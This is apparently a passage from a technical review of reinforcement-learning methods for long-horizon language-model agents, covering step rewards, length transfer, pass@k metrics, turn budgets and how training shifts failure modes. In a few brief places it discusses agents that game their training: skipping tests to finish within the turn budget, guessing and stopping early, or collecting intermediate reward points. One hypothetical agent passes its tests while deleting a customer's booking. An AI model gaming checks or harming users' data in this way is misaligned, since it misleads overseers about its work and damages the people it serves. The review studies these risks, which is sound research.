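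The method needs recordings of successful attempts and an environment that can restart from the middle of a task. In the reverse stage, the agent always starts from a correct history, so it can practice fixing its own earlier mistakes only in the forward stage. The tasks were short, with at most 50 turns on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop.

### Rewarding points along the way

A developer can also leave the task at full length and reward progress. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) take one reference solution per task and list its intermediate results. They split each attempt into segments and reward each segment for every listed result it newly reaches.

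Rewarding the agent for reaching points could teach it to collect them instead of finishing the task. An agent that solved the task by another route might reach few of the listed points and receive less reward than one that failed late. The method therefore counts a point as reached once the agent has reached everything that depends on it. Reaching the final answer counts as reaching every point, so no attempt can receive more reward than a successful one.

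The researchers prove that the best possible policy is then the same as with an outcome reward, provided some policy succeeds every time. This guarantee has little bearing on weaker agents. On a task with ten points, an agent that always reaches nine and never finishes earns 9. One that finishes half its attempts and reaches two points in the others earns 6 on average, so training would favour the agent that never finishes. Potential-based shaping avoids this by taking the credit back when an attempt ends, but failed attempts then get no extra credit overall.

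A second proof concerns the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the average update relative to its random variation. If the agent reaches each of n points with probability p, the ratio for an outcome reward shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). At 90% per point, going from 20 points to 50 makes the ratio 4.9 times smaller, and the agent needs about 24 times as many attempts to compensate. With a reward for each segment, and under some extra conditions, the ratio shrinks no faster than 1/log n.

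In experiments on GSM-Infinite, a generator of synthetic maths problems, the benefit depended on the number of steps from the given facts to the answer, which was 8, 16 or 24. Each method was used to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 400 million tokens.

| Reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
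| Points, one reward for the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, one reward per segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Rewarding segments was slightly worse than rewarding the final answer on the shortest problems, but five times as successful at 16 steps. Rewarding the final answer fails abruptly between 8 and 16 steps, as expected from the loss of signal.

These problems have no obvious segments, so the system cut each attempt into four equal parts, and a Gemini model judged which points each part had reached. To choose the judge's prompt, the researchers gave the model growing portions of the reference solution and measured how often it could finish from there. A good judge's score should rise with that success rate. A developer could use the same check on agents by restarting them from points along a successful attempt. Fu and colleagues leave extended multi-turn tasks and agentic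 coding to future work.

### Whether skill on short tasks carries over

All four methods rely on the assumption that practice at one length helps at the next. Motwani and colleagues tested this directly at every stage of their curriculum by measuring success at lengths the agent never trained on.

| Longest chain in training | 4 problems | 5 problems | 6 problems | 7 problems | 8 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
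| No training | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 12.1% | 6.3% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 8.6% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 18.8% | 9.8% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 2.2% |

Some skill carries over to longer chains, since training on chains of up to three problems more than doubled success on chains of four and five. For the longest chains, the percentages are consistent with tests of about 400 chains per length. If so, the final model solved roughly 35 chains of six to eight problems, and the untrained model solved about 3. The gap remained when the model had up to 128 attempts at each chain, so training did more than raise the frequency of solutions the model could already find.

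But much of the gain on longer chains may come from the part the model had practised. Training on chains of up to three problems multiplied success on three-problem chains by 1.9 and on five-problem chains by 2.4. If the model solved the first three problems of a five-problem chain as often as it solved a three-problem chain, its success on the last two, after solving the first three, rose only from about 18% to 23%. With so few solved chains, that rise could be chance. The final model solved 86% of single problems. If it had solved each problem in a chain at that rate, it would have solved 30% of eight-problem chains, but it solved 2.2%.

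These chains also mix length with difficulty. Each answer changes the numbers in the next question, and a question written for a 3-page letter may be harder with a 37-page one. This may explain part of the large drop from one problem to two. To separate the effects, the researchers could have given the model the altered second question alone, with the right number filled in. They also trained a larger model on chains that keep each question's original numbers, and report that it improved too.

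The model also improved on harder problems that aren't chains. Its average score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or from about 1.5 to 3.2 of the 30 problems, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems. This is evidence of transfer to more difficult problems, which also take more steps to solve. Its score on long-document tasks, which test how much text a model can use, rose from 35.0% to 37.9%. Chen and colleagues treat that ability as independent of task length, because a model can work through a long task with a short context if a harness keeps summarising its earlier work.

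The agent experiments don't directly test tasks longer than those used in training. KLong was trained on paper reproduction and then tested on software repair and terminal work, which need about a tenth of the turns and time, so its results concern transfer from long tasks to short ones. Its gains on these shorter tasks were small, such as an increase from 304 to 314 solved tasks out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified. Long-MDR's main evaluation used fewer turns than its final training stage.

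Fu and colleagues did test with a larger budget than they used in training, though for reasoning in a single reply. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems that it almost never solved, with a limit of either 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and tested it with 16,000. The model trained with the 4,000-token limit did as well as the other or better. The one trained with 8,000 tokens learned to guess an answer and stop, probably because it could sometimes finish in time by rushing. At 4,000 tokens, the model could not succeed, so it earned rewards only for reaching intermediate points, and rushing did not increase them.

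The same thing could happen as the turn budget grows. While the budget is barely large enough, the booking agent may learn to skip the tests to finish in time, and then keep skipping them when it has more turns. One possible remedy is to vary the turn budget randomly during training.

### What chained problems leave out

In h1, an early mistake carries forward because a wrong first answer makes every later answer wrong. But the mistake exists only as a number in the model's own text. The questions don't change, and the model can go back and recalculate without penalty. When the booking agent edits the wrong function, it changes the files that later commands read, and new work may build on the mistake. Undoing the damage then takes extra turns.

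Chains also present every step in advance and in order. An agent repairing a bug has to work out the next step, decide when it has finished, and find the relevant lines in long tool output. Each link in a chain needs one number from the previous link, while a real task may depend on an instruction from 30 turns earlier. In some test tasks, the steps don't depend on each other at all. In one of the synthetic tests by Fu and colleagues, the model solves n separate arithmetic puzzles, so an error in one doesn't affect the others. Success on such a test shows that the agent can work accurately for a long time, but not that it can cope with its own mistakes.

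### Holding out lengths

A developer can test whether training on short tasks helps on long ones by setting aside some task lengths before training begins and using them only for testing. The tasks should come from one family and involve the same kinds of step. In the booking example, a task might require repairing one fault, or several faults that each appear only after the previous one is repaired. The developer should measure length by the number of turns in a reference solution, not in the agent's own attempt, because failed attempts are often longer. In Long-MDR's training, incorrect attempts used more tool calls on average than correct ones at every step.

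If an agent trains on tasks of 5, 10 and 20 steps, the developer could hold out 15-step tasks to check that it hasn't just adapted to the trained lengths, and 40- and 80-step tasks to see how far the skill extends. An agent that succeeds on 54% of the 20-step tasks gets about 97% of steps right. If that rate holds on longer tasks, the agent should succeed on about 30% of the 40-step tasks and 9% of the 80-step ones. A 10% success rate at 40 steps would mean that longer tasks require something the agent didn't learn. With 100 tasks at that length, the 95% margin around 30% is 9 points, so the test could detect such a shortfall. The 80-step test needs several times as many tasks because the expected success rate is so low.

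Other tests can help to explain a shortfall:

- **Difficulty.** The agent attempts single steps taken from the long tasks, starting from a correct state. If it fails these more often than steps from short tasks, the long tasks contain harder steps.
- **Context size.** The agent attempts a 10-step task with enough irrelevant tool output added to make it as long to read as a 40-step task. If success falls, some of the problem is the amount of text.
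- **Earlier mistakes.** The agent takes over a task in which someone has planted an error, either one step or 20 steps earlier, with later work built on it. This measures the skill that chains leave out.

The shared turn budget should be generous at every task length. Otherwise, an agent that works slowly but correctly would appear unable to handle long tasks.

The developer also needs two comparison agents trained with the same computing power, one only on the shortest tasks and one on the held-out lengths as well. The second shows how large the gain could have been. In the h1 results, full training raised success on five-problem chains by 6.3 points, from 3.6% to 9.8%, and training that stopped at chains of three raised it by 5.1 points. The shorter lengths gave about four fifths of the gain, although the model that stopped early had also trained for fewer steps. If an agent gets a similar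 share on tasks with real tools, the developer can skip the longest training attempts, but if it gets almost none, the developer has to include the longest tasks in training.

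## Checking whether single-attempt success rose, and why

Training can raise single-attempt success (pass@1) by making an agent succeed more often on tasks it already solved sometimes, or by enabling it to solve tasks it never solved before. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, helps distinguish the two because, when k is large, it approximates the share of tasks the agent can solve at all.

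In a made-up set of 100 tasks, the untrained agent solves 40 every time, 30 half the time and 30 never. One kind of training makes it more consistent, so it solves the middle 30 tasks 90% of the time. Another kind teaches it to succeed half the time on 24 of the 30 tasks it had always failed.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55% | 70% | 44% |
| More consistent on the same tasks | 67% | 70% | 62% |
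| Able to solve new tasks | 67% | 94% | 47% |

Both kinds of training raise pass@1 by 12 points, but the first mainly raises pass^3 and the second mainly raises pass@8.

For c successes in N runs, an unbiased estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Before training, the gap between pass@1 and pass@k shows how much consistency alone could add. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026) measured this gap for a planning model before reinforcement learning. On one test set, the model succeeded on 85.4% of single attempts and solved 97.0% of tasks at least once in ten attempts. It solved 61% of the tasks all ten times, 36% sometimes and 3% never. But Milletarì and Kundu warn that pass@k describes only the current model and neither predicts nor limits what training can achieve.

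Failing k times in a row also doesn't prove that a task is beyond the agent. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing 64 attempts in a row. Whether a task counts as newly solvable after training therefore depends on how many attempts the developer allowed the untrained agent.

### The debate over single replies

In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems that a model answers in a single reply. The models with reinforcement learning solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the original models caught up when both had many. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning mostly made models better at producing solutions they could already find.

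In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in newer models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 problems from the AIME maths competition, sampling 512 replies per problem.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |

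In an 8-billion-parameter pair, the untrained model also overtook the trained one by 256 attempts. Lucky guesses may explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would solve about 23% of problems, and a model that gives more varied answers has more chances to guess correctly. In 16 replies, the untrained 4B model gave 9.4 different answers on average and the trained one gave 8.0.

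Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of the gain in pass@1 the untrained model could recover with help from the trained one. They used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, and let the untrained model write everything else. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the untrained model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. Much of the gain therefore came from steering the model towards reasoning it could already do. But the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, more than the trained model alone, so the trained model's own pass@k can understate how useful its token choices are.

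Other researchers disagree with the 2025 conclusion. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which prolonged training let models solve new problems, and another that attributes such gains to new combinations of existing skills.

### Attempts and turns

An agent's success depends on how many turns each attempt allows, as well as on how many attempts it gets. To find the nationality of a film's director, it has to search for the director first and then for the nationality. An agent allowed one search per attempt can only guess, however often it tries. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced Pass@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use at most T turns.

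They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions that need two searches, once with GRPO and once with supervised fine-tuning on expert trajectories. For each kind of question, the table shows how many of 100 test questions each model solved at least once in 64 attempts of up to five turns each.

| Questions | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
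| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

The GRPO agent did about as well as the untrained agent when given one or a few attempts, and did better only when given many. This is the reverse of the single-reply pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training taught the agent to solve new questions, but pass@1 hardly changed.

The evidence that training gave the agent new abilities is weak. On questions with dependent searches, the GRPO agent solved five that the untrained agent never solved and failed on one that the untrained agent solved. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The evidence for an advantage over the fine-tuned agent is stronger. The GRPO agent alone solved nine questions and the fine-tuned agent alone solved one, a split that would be at least that uneven by chance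 about 2% of the time.

### What multi-turn training improved

Zhu and colleagues ran a broader test. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO, GiGPO and PPO, mainly on four tasks:

- FrozenLake, the grid game, with up to 70 turns.
- DeepCoder-MT, programming problems in which the agent submits a whole program each turn and reads the test results, with up to 10 turns.
- BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, with up to 24 turns.
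- InterCode-SQL, database queries, with up to 10 turns.

The prompt always included the number of turns the agent had left. With the full turn budget, the trained agents beat the untrained ones as the number of attempts rose to 128. The same result held for two models from other families and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The untrained agents didn't catch up, although they had on single replies.

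The lead disappeared when the agents had few turns. The table shows the share of tasks that the 8B agents solved at least once in eight attempts (pass@8).

| Task | Quarter budget, untrained | Quarter budget, GRPO | Full budget, untrained | Full budget, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| BFCL | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
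| InterCode-SQL | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

With at least half the turns, the GRPO agent led on every task. The 4B agents showed the same pattern, except for a tie on InterCode-SQL at the quarter budget. The turn limits did not make the tasks impossible, since an agent can in principle write a correct program or query on its first turn, and on the other two tasks the highest possible score was still well above what either agent achieved.

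These figures are pass@8, so they don't directly show whether single-attempt success rose. The best evidence is that the average reward for a whole attempt at DeepCoder-MT rose by 0.33 during training. If the reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, pass@1 rose by 33 percentage points, while pass@8 rose by about 10. Most of the improvement on that task would then be greater consistency, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different test settings.

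### Better repairs without better steps

Zhu and colleagues next tested whether the trained agent makes better decisions at each step. They collected situations from the middle of attempts, half from the untrained 4B agent and half from the GRPO-trained one. In each situation, they sampled 16 next actions from each agent and compared the average quality of the two agents' actions. On FrozenLake, they measured quality by computing an action's exact value, assuming perfect play afterwards. On DeepCoder-MT, they used the share of tests the submitted program passed.

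They then repeated the comparison just after an error. On FrozenLake, the error was a random move away from the goal. On DeepCoder-MT, a small model damaged the program so that it passed fewer tests.

| Measure | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent's action better, ordinary situations | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Trained agent's action better, just after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Task completed after an error, untrained agent | 22.9% | 38.6% |
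| Task completed after an error, trained agent | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained agent was no better than the untrained agent in ordinary situations, and on average slightly worse, but it was clearly better at recovering. It also tended to do worse than the untrained agent early in an attempt and better later. On BFCL, the researchers gave both agents the same 191 conversations ending in a failed tool call. The trained agent corrected the call on its next turn 41.4% of the time and the untrained agent 27.2%, a difference well outside the margin of error.

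Step quality declined gradually. On DeepCoder-MT, the average quality of single steps, measured on a fixed set of situations, fell by 0.10 while the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.33. Step quality declined similarly on FrozenLake.

The researchers describe their error situations as proxies. The errors happened one step earlier, so the results provide little evidence about mistakes that surface many turns later, which were typical of Hu and colleagues' desktop agents. The researchers could score steps exactly on only two tasks. The scores may also undervalue useful exploration, because a rough program that passes few tests can still show the agent what to fix.

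Zhu and colleagues also measured, on Terminal-Bench, how likely the untrained model was to write the trained agent's text. The untrained model gave the trained agent's single actions nearly as high a probability as its own. Over complete attempts, however, the trained model gave the trained agent's successful trajectories a much higher probability than the untrained model did. The log ratio of the two probabilities was about 228, compared with 26 for the untrained agent's successful trajectories. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training made the agent better at combining ordinary steps into a long, successful attempt.

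The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. The test of single actions covered only the actions, while the test of whole attempts also included the agent's reasoning, so some of the shift may be in how the agent words its reasoning. A model also tends to give its own text a higher probability than another model does, and these small differences add up over a long attempt. The untrained model could reach the same result with different text.

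### Why rewarding whole attempts favours repair

Rewarding finished tasks can itself produce this pattern. Suppose the booking agent makes one important edit and, if the edit is wrong, tries to repair it. The following numbers are made up.

| Agent | First edit right | Wrong edits repaired | Success with turns to repair | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60% | 30% | 72% | 60% |
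| Better first edits | 70% | 30% | 79% | 70% |
| Better repairs, worse first edits | 55% | 75% | 89% | 55% |

If training allows enough turns for repairs, the agent with the worst first edits earns the highest reward. That agent also does worse than the untrained agent when turns run short, as the GRPO agents did at the quarter budget.

The reward also becomes less informative about the first edit as repairs improve. In this example, an attempt with a right first edit always succeeds, and one with a wrong first edit succeeds with probability r, the repair rate. The training signal for getting the first edit right is the difference, 1 − r, which falls from 0.70 to 0.25 as r rises from 30% to 75%. GRPO also gives every step in an attempt equal credit, so it reinforces wrong edits that the agent later repaired.

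This explains why step quality might stop improving, but it could also decline, because a poor step sometimes does the agent little harm. On DeepCoder-MT, a rough first program uses one of ten turns and returns test results that help the agent write the next program. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues point out that ordinary training treats quick and slow solutions alike as long as both finish within the budget. No experiment isolates this cause, but their attempts to fix the problem partly test it.

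### Rewarding steps and varying the budget

Rewarding individual steps should help if the trouble is that whole-attempt rewards ignore the quality of steps, and on FrozenLake it did. Rewards based on exact action values kept the agent's success more stable across budgets. GiGPO, which compares actions taken in the same state, also helped there. With the 4B model and a quarter of the turns, GiGPO reached 38.4% and PPO 38.5%, compared with 28.7% for GRPO and 30.3% for the untrained model.

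The benefit mostly disappeared on tasks where steps are harder to score. On DeepCoder-MT at the same budget, GiGPO reached 28.8% and PPO 29.5%, both below the untrained model's 34.0%. On BFCL, the three trained 4B agents scored between 2.5% and 4.2%, close to the untrained model's 3.0%. Zhu and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol's 0-to-10 rating of each action as a process reward, but report that even this strong judge couldn't score steps consistently well, especially on BFCL.

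Their alternative, BudgetMix, leaves the reward unchanged and varies the number of turns. For each training task, the system randomly picks one of ten turn budgets, ranging from 10% to 100% of the full budget, and tells the agent which one it has. An attempt that runs out of turns earns nothing. All 16 attempts at a task share the same budget, so GRPO doesn't reward some of them for having had more turns. The agent has to get early steps right when the budget is small, but can still practise long attempts when it is large.

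The table shows pass@8 for the 8B agents, averaged over the four tasks.

| Turns allowed | Untrained | GRPO, full budget in training | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.9% | 23.6% | 32.5% |
| 50% | 39.8% | 45.3% | 51.1% |
| 75% | 43.6% | 53.5% | 57.8% |
| 100% | 48.5% | 59.7% | 61.0% |

Averaged across both model sizes and all three training methods, BudgetMix raised pass@8 by 7.5 points at the quarter budget, 5.3 at half, 4.0 at three quarters and 1.3 at the full budget. At the full budget it was ahead in 22 of 24 comparisons, though usually by very little. The agents' step quality stayed level or rose slightly during training. BudgetMix should also reduce training compute, because the average budget is about 55% of the full one.

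Part of the gain at small budgets may come from learning to use the turn count in the prompt. Agents trained with the full budget never practised with a low limit, so prompts stating one were unfamiliar to them. A developer whose agents won't be told their limit can't assume the same gains. The main results also don't include the spread between training runs, or pass@1 at any budget.

### Fewer errors and better recovery together

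Reinforcement learning sometimes changes the error rate. In *KnowCoder-A1*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by querying a large database of facts. They first fine-tuned it on a small set of successful trajectories, then used GRPO with a reward based on the final answer. The reward initially gave generous credit for correct but incomplete answers and later required complete ones.

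On GrailQA, one of three test sets, the agent's average F1 score, which balances the correctness and completeness of its answers, rose from 63.1% after fine-tuning to 80.5% after reinforcement learning. The agent wrote each test answer without randomness, so the gain is in single-attempt performance. As the training reward rose, the agent made fewer invalid tool calls and its attempts became shorter.

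The researchers also sorted training attempts into three groups: those that found a right answer directly, those that found one after an error or an empty result, and those that failed. The combined share of the first two groups grew. They then plotted each question's average reward against its average number of errors and empty results. Early in training, questions with more errors earned clearly lower rewards. Later, many questions earned high rewards despite several errors, and more questions were answered with no errors. In terms of the error formula, the error rate per step fell and the repair rate rose.

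This evidence is weaker than it sounds because an attempt counted as successful if it found any one of the correct answers, and an empty result may come from a sensible query. The findings also don't contradict those of Zhu and colleagues, who compared agents in identical situations. An agent can make fewer errors over its own attempts partly because it gets into fewer difficult situations.

Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce errors by deducting 0.2 from the reward for each database term the agent invented and each query that timed out, up to 0.5. This lowered the F1 score on GrailQA from 80.5% to 73.0% when the penalty applied throughout reinforcement learning, and to 78.1% when it applied only in the later phase. Scores also fell on the other two test sets. The researchers suspect that the penalties discouraged the trial and error that leads to correct answers. Step rewards can therefore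 do harm even when they identify mistakes correctly, if they discourage mistakes the agent learns from.

### Whether success became repeatable

Few studies report pass^k both before and after training. One that does, *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026), reports higher pass^k for customer-service agents after supervised fine-tuning, but only in a chart whose caption doesn't separate trained models from untrained ones.

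The clearest figures come from studies described earlier, and they differ. With SENTINEL, pass@1 and pass^3 rose together, so the ratio of pass^3 to pass@1 barely moved, from 65% to 68%. In the tool-use tests by Ren and colleagues, the share of solved tasks that the agent solved on all three attempts more than doubled. One possible reason for the difference is that the SENTINEL agent already succeeded fairly consistently before training. There are too few studies to tell which result is typical.

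*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a way to measure the change by running each task several times before and after training and sorting the tasks by whether the agent solved them every time, sometimes or never. McNemar's test then compares the number of tasks that became consistently solved with the number that stopped being consistently solved. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, 14 became consistently solved and 5 stopped being so. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so the net gain of nine tasks would not be firm evidence that the agent had become more reliable.

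## Checking whether failures were removed or moved

An agent can succeed more often after training and still fail in new ways. For example, the booking agent might stop giving up after an error message but start editing the wrong function. Failures can move to four places, and a developer needs different evidence to find them in each.

| Where the failure went | Booking example | Evidence needed |
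|---|---|---|
| Another type | The agent no longer gives up, but edits the wrong function | Failures of each type per 100 attempts, with the same labels before and after, and both results for each task |
| A later step | The agent finds the right function, then breaks payments while fixing the date | Failure rate at each stage, among attempts that reach it |
| An untrained fault | The agent copes with timeouts, but believes an old test report | Success under a fault that training left out, before and after |
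| A harm the score ignores | The agent passes the tests, but deletes a customer's booking on the way | A separate count of such harms, in successful attempts as well as failed ones |

### ToolRL-DR: leaving a fault out of training

*AgentRobustBench* tests models on 199 short tasks that each need a tool call. In one, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the model can choose between tools that look up a country's capital, largest city or population. The benchmark alters the tasks in 22 ways, 16 of which change only the text the model reads. These add typos to the request, reword a tool's description, add a second tool with the same name, or give a tool a name that wrongly suggests it is cheap or fast. The other six make the model's first call return an error message, such as a timeout or a refused login. The model then gets one more turn, and it succeeds if that turn contains the correct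 call.

The researchers also trained a model with 3 billion parameters. They started from ToolRL, a public recipe that uses GRPO on 4,000 tool-use examples, and replaced the examples with versions altered in the 16 text-based ways. They call the result ToolRL-DR, for domain randomization. They deliberately left failing tools out of training, so any improvement on runtime errors would have to carry over from training on the altered text.

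| Version of the 3B model | Success, working tools | Success after a runtime error | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning, normal examples | 59.8% | 2.1% | 57.7 points |
| ToolRL, normal examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 points |
| ToolRL-DR, half the examples altered | 65.8% | 42.6% | 23.2 points |
| ToolRL-DR, all examples altered | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 points |

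Training on altered text with ToolRL-DR reduced the drop from 31.5 points after ordinary ToolRL to 23.1, or by about 27%. But the untrained model's drop was 23.7 points, so by this measure ToolRL-DR only undid the damage from ordinary training. Success after a runtime error improved slightly more, from 37.1% before training to 41.2% after ToolRL-DR, compared with 32.3% after ordinary ToolRL. About half of the 8.9-point gain over ordinary ToolRL therefore restored a lost ability. The other 4 points could be due to chance, since the test was built on 199 tasks.

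Ordinary training seems to have moved failures to a condition it didn't cover. The test includes three models trained with the public ToolRL recipe and their untrained counterparts. Training raised the models' success with working tools by 13.1, 3.0 and 11.0 points but lowered their success after a runtime error by 4.3, 4.8 and 1.2 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but all three models showed one. The supervised model is the extreme case. It could hardly recover from a failing tool, but its success with working tools changed by one point, so a developer who tested only with working tools would have missed the problem.

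The researchers also looked at how the models failed. Each of the 199 tasks appears with six kinds of runtime error, which gives 1,194 tests. The table compares the model trained on normal examples with the one trained on fully altered examples. The ToolRL-DR counts for abandoned and wrong calls are calculated from published percentages.

| Result of the second turn | ToolRL | ToolRL-DR |
|---|---|---|
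| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
| Abandoned: text only, no call | 380 | about 240 |
| Wrong call | 428 | about 462 |
| All failures | 808 | 702 |

ToolRL-DR abandoned about 140 fewer tests than ToolRL. Successes rose by 106 and wrong calls by 34, so about three quarters of the drop in abandoned tests was a real gain and the rest reappeared as wrong calls. The researchers explain the transfer by persistence, since a model that tries again after an error succeeds more often but also makes more wrong calls. Persistence can account for much of the gain, because successes would have risen by about 66 if the 140 extra calls had been correct as often as ToolRL's. The other 40 successes would have to come from more accurate calls, but an improvement that small could be chance.

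A smaller experiment tested whether training on one kind of altered text helps with another. When a tool's name or description was misleading about cost or speed, ToolRL succeeded 18.8% of the time. Training only on the other kinds of altered text raised this to 23.0%, and training on a set of the same size that included misleading tools raised it to 30.3%. Training without misleading tools therefore produced about a third of the improvement that training with them did.

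These results come from one small model and single requests. The error always hits the first call and the test ends after one retry, so the results don't show what the agent would do after a second or third error, or whether an error at turn 30 would have the same effect. Six versions of each task provide much less evidence than 1,194 separate tasks would. Some tests labeled "abandoned" may have been badly formatted retries, because the scoring program treats a call it can't read as no call.

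### A changed mix can be what progress looks like

The mix of failures can change without any failures having moved, because training usually fixes the easier ones first. The harder ones should then make up a larger share of what is left, even if there are no more of them than before.

The number of failures of one type can rise without the agent getting worse at anything. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts fail before the first edit, and 30% of the rest fail later. Then 18 attempts fail late and 42 succeed. If training cuts the early failures to 10, 27 attempts fail late and 63 succeed. There are more late failures because more attempts reach the later stage, where the failure rate is still 30%. The developer therefore needs the failure rate among attempts that reach each stage.

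By the same calculation, about 53% of the tests in which the model made a second call had a wrong call with ToolRL, compared with 48% with ToolRL-DR. Wrong calls rose from 428 to 462 with ToolRL-DR because the model made more calls, though each call was at least as likely to be right. The rise is also within the margin of error.

To find out whether individual failures moved, the developer has to compare each test's result before and after training. The ToolRL-DR totals are consistent with two very different outcomes. In one, 140 abandoned tests became 106 successes and 34 wrong calls. In the other, all 140 became wrong calls, while 106 tests that used to end in a wrong call became successes. The models generated text without randomness here, so pairing the results would have been easy, but the main results give only the totals.

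Training leaves some failures in place. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer questions about detailed images. The models could use a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image. At 21 points in training, they tested each model with and without the tool. The difference between the two scores equals the failures that access to the tool fixes minus the successes it spoils.

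Before training, offering the tool to the 7B model lowered its accuracy from 48.4% to 42.2%. The 8B model, which had seen the tool before, improved from 53.0% to 61.2% with it. In both models, training steadily reduced the number of problems they solved without the tool but failed with it. The number they solved only with the tool soon stopped increasing in the 7B model and fell in the 8B model. Most of the improvement had little to do with the tool. By the researchers' measure, the tool accounted for 30% of the total change in the 7B model and 22% in the 8B model, and models trained without any tool reached almost the same tool-free accuracy.

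The researchers then examined 370 questions that the 7B model failed without the tool, both before and after training, and that the trained model also failed with the tool available. In 271 of them, the trained model never used the tool. Two of the researchers read 100 of these and judged that it should have used the tool in 82. In the remaining 99 of the 370, the model used the tool but cropped the wrong part of the image 52 times and answered wrongly from a good crop 37 times. Training had made the tool less harmful but had not taught the model to use it on the questions where it was needed.

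That conclusion depends on which failures the researchers count. The model's success rate with the tool rose substantially on the questions it had failed at the start, but barely changed on the questions it still failed without the tool at each later point. The first set includes questions the model has since learned to answer without help, which makes its use of the tool look better. The second set keeps only the hardest questions, which makes improvement difficult to see. A flat success rate on the second set is therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped improving, and a developer should report both rates.

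### EmbodyAgent: a wave of errors

Training can also create failures that aren't explained by easier tasks dropping out of the mix. In *EmbodyAgent*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to control a simulated robot arm by writing short Python programs. The model receives each program's result, including any error message, before writing the next. They fine-tuned it on successful attempts by a stronger model, then used GRPO-style reinforcement learning. After every round, they tested it on the same 100 starting positions across ten tasks.

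| Test attempts out of 100 | Before reinforcement learning | Rounds 24–32 | Round 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 14 | Fell from 40 to 34 | 84 |
| Attempts with runtime errors | 5 | 63–69 | 14 |
| Failures that used up the robot's movement steps | 85 | Not reported | At most 3 |
| Failures that used up the 150 model calls | At most 1 | Not reported | 13 |

The categories overlap, so the rows don't add up to 100. Over the whole run, training removed 70 of the 86 failures. In most of the remaining 16, the agent ran out of turns, often with errors in its programs, a kind of failure that had been rare before. It had stopped running out of movement steps. Some failures therefore moved, but far fewer appeared in the new form than disappeared from the old one.

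Runtime errors affected fewer than 5% of test attempts during rounds 11 to 20, then surged from round 21, in the middle of the run. The success rate kept rising until about round 26, so it didn't reveal the problem for about six rounds. It then fell while errors stayed high. An agent that writes programs can make a runtime error on any turn, so the surge must have come from a change in the agent's behavior, not from more attempts reaching a risky stage.

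Dai and colleagues trace the surge to a feedback loop in training. A failed program leaves its error message in the history, and the model tends to write more faulty programs after reading it. If the attempt still succeeds, reinforcement learning rewards every program in it, including the faulty ones. The reward included a penalty of 0.05 for each error, but the way GRPO scales rewards can cancel it. Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds after three errors and earns 0.85, while the other seven fail without errors and earn 0. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +2.47, the same as it would get with a perfect reward of 1. The penalty can change the advantage only if another attempt in the group has a nonzero reward. If a second attempt succeeds with no errors, it gets +1.79 and the one with errors still gets +1.44.

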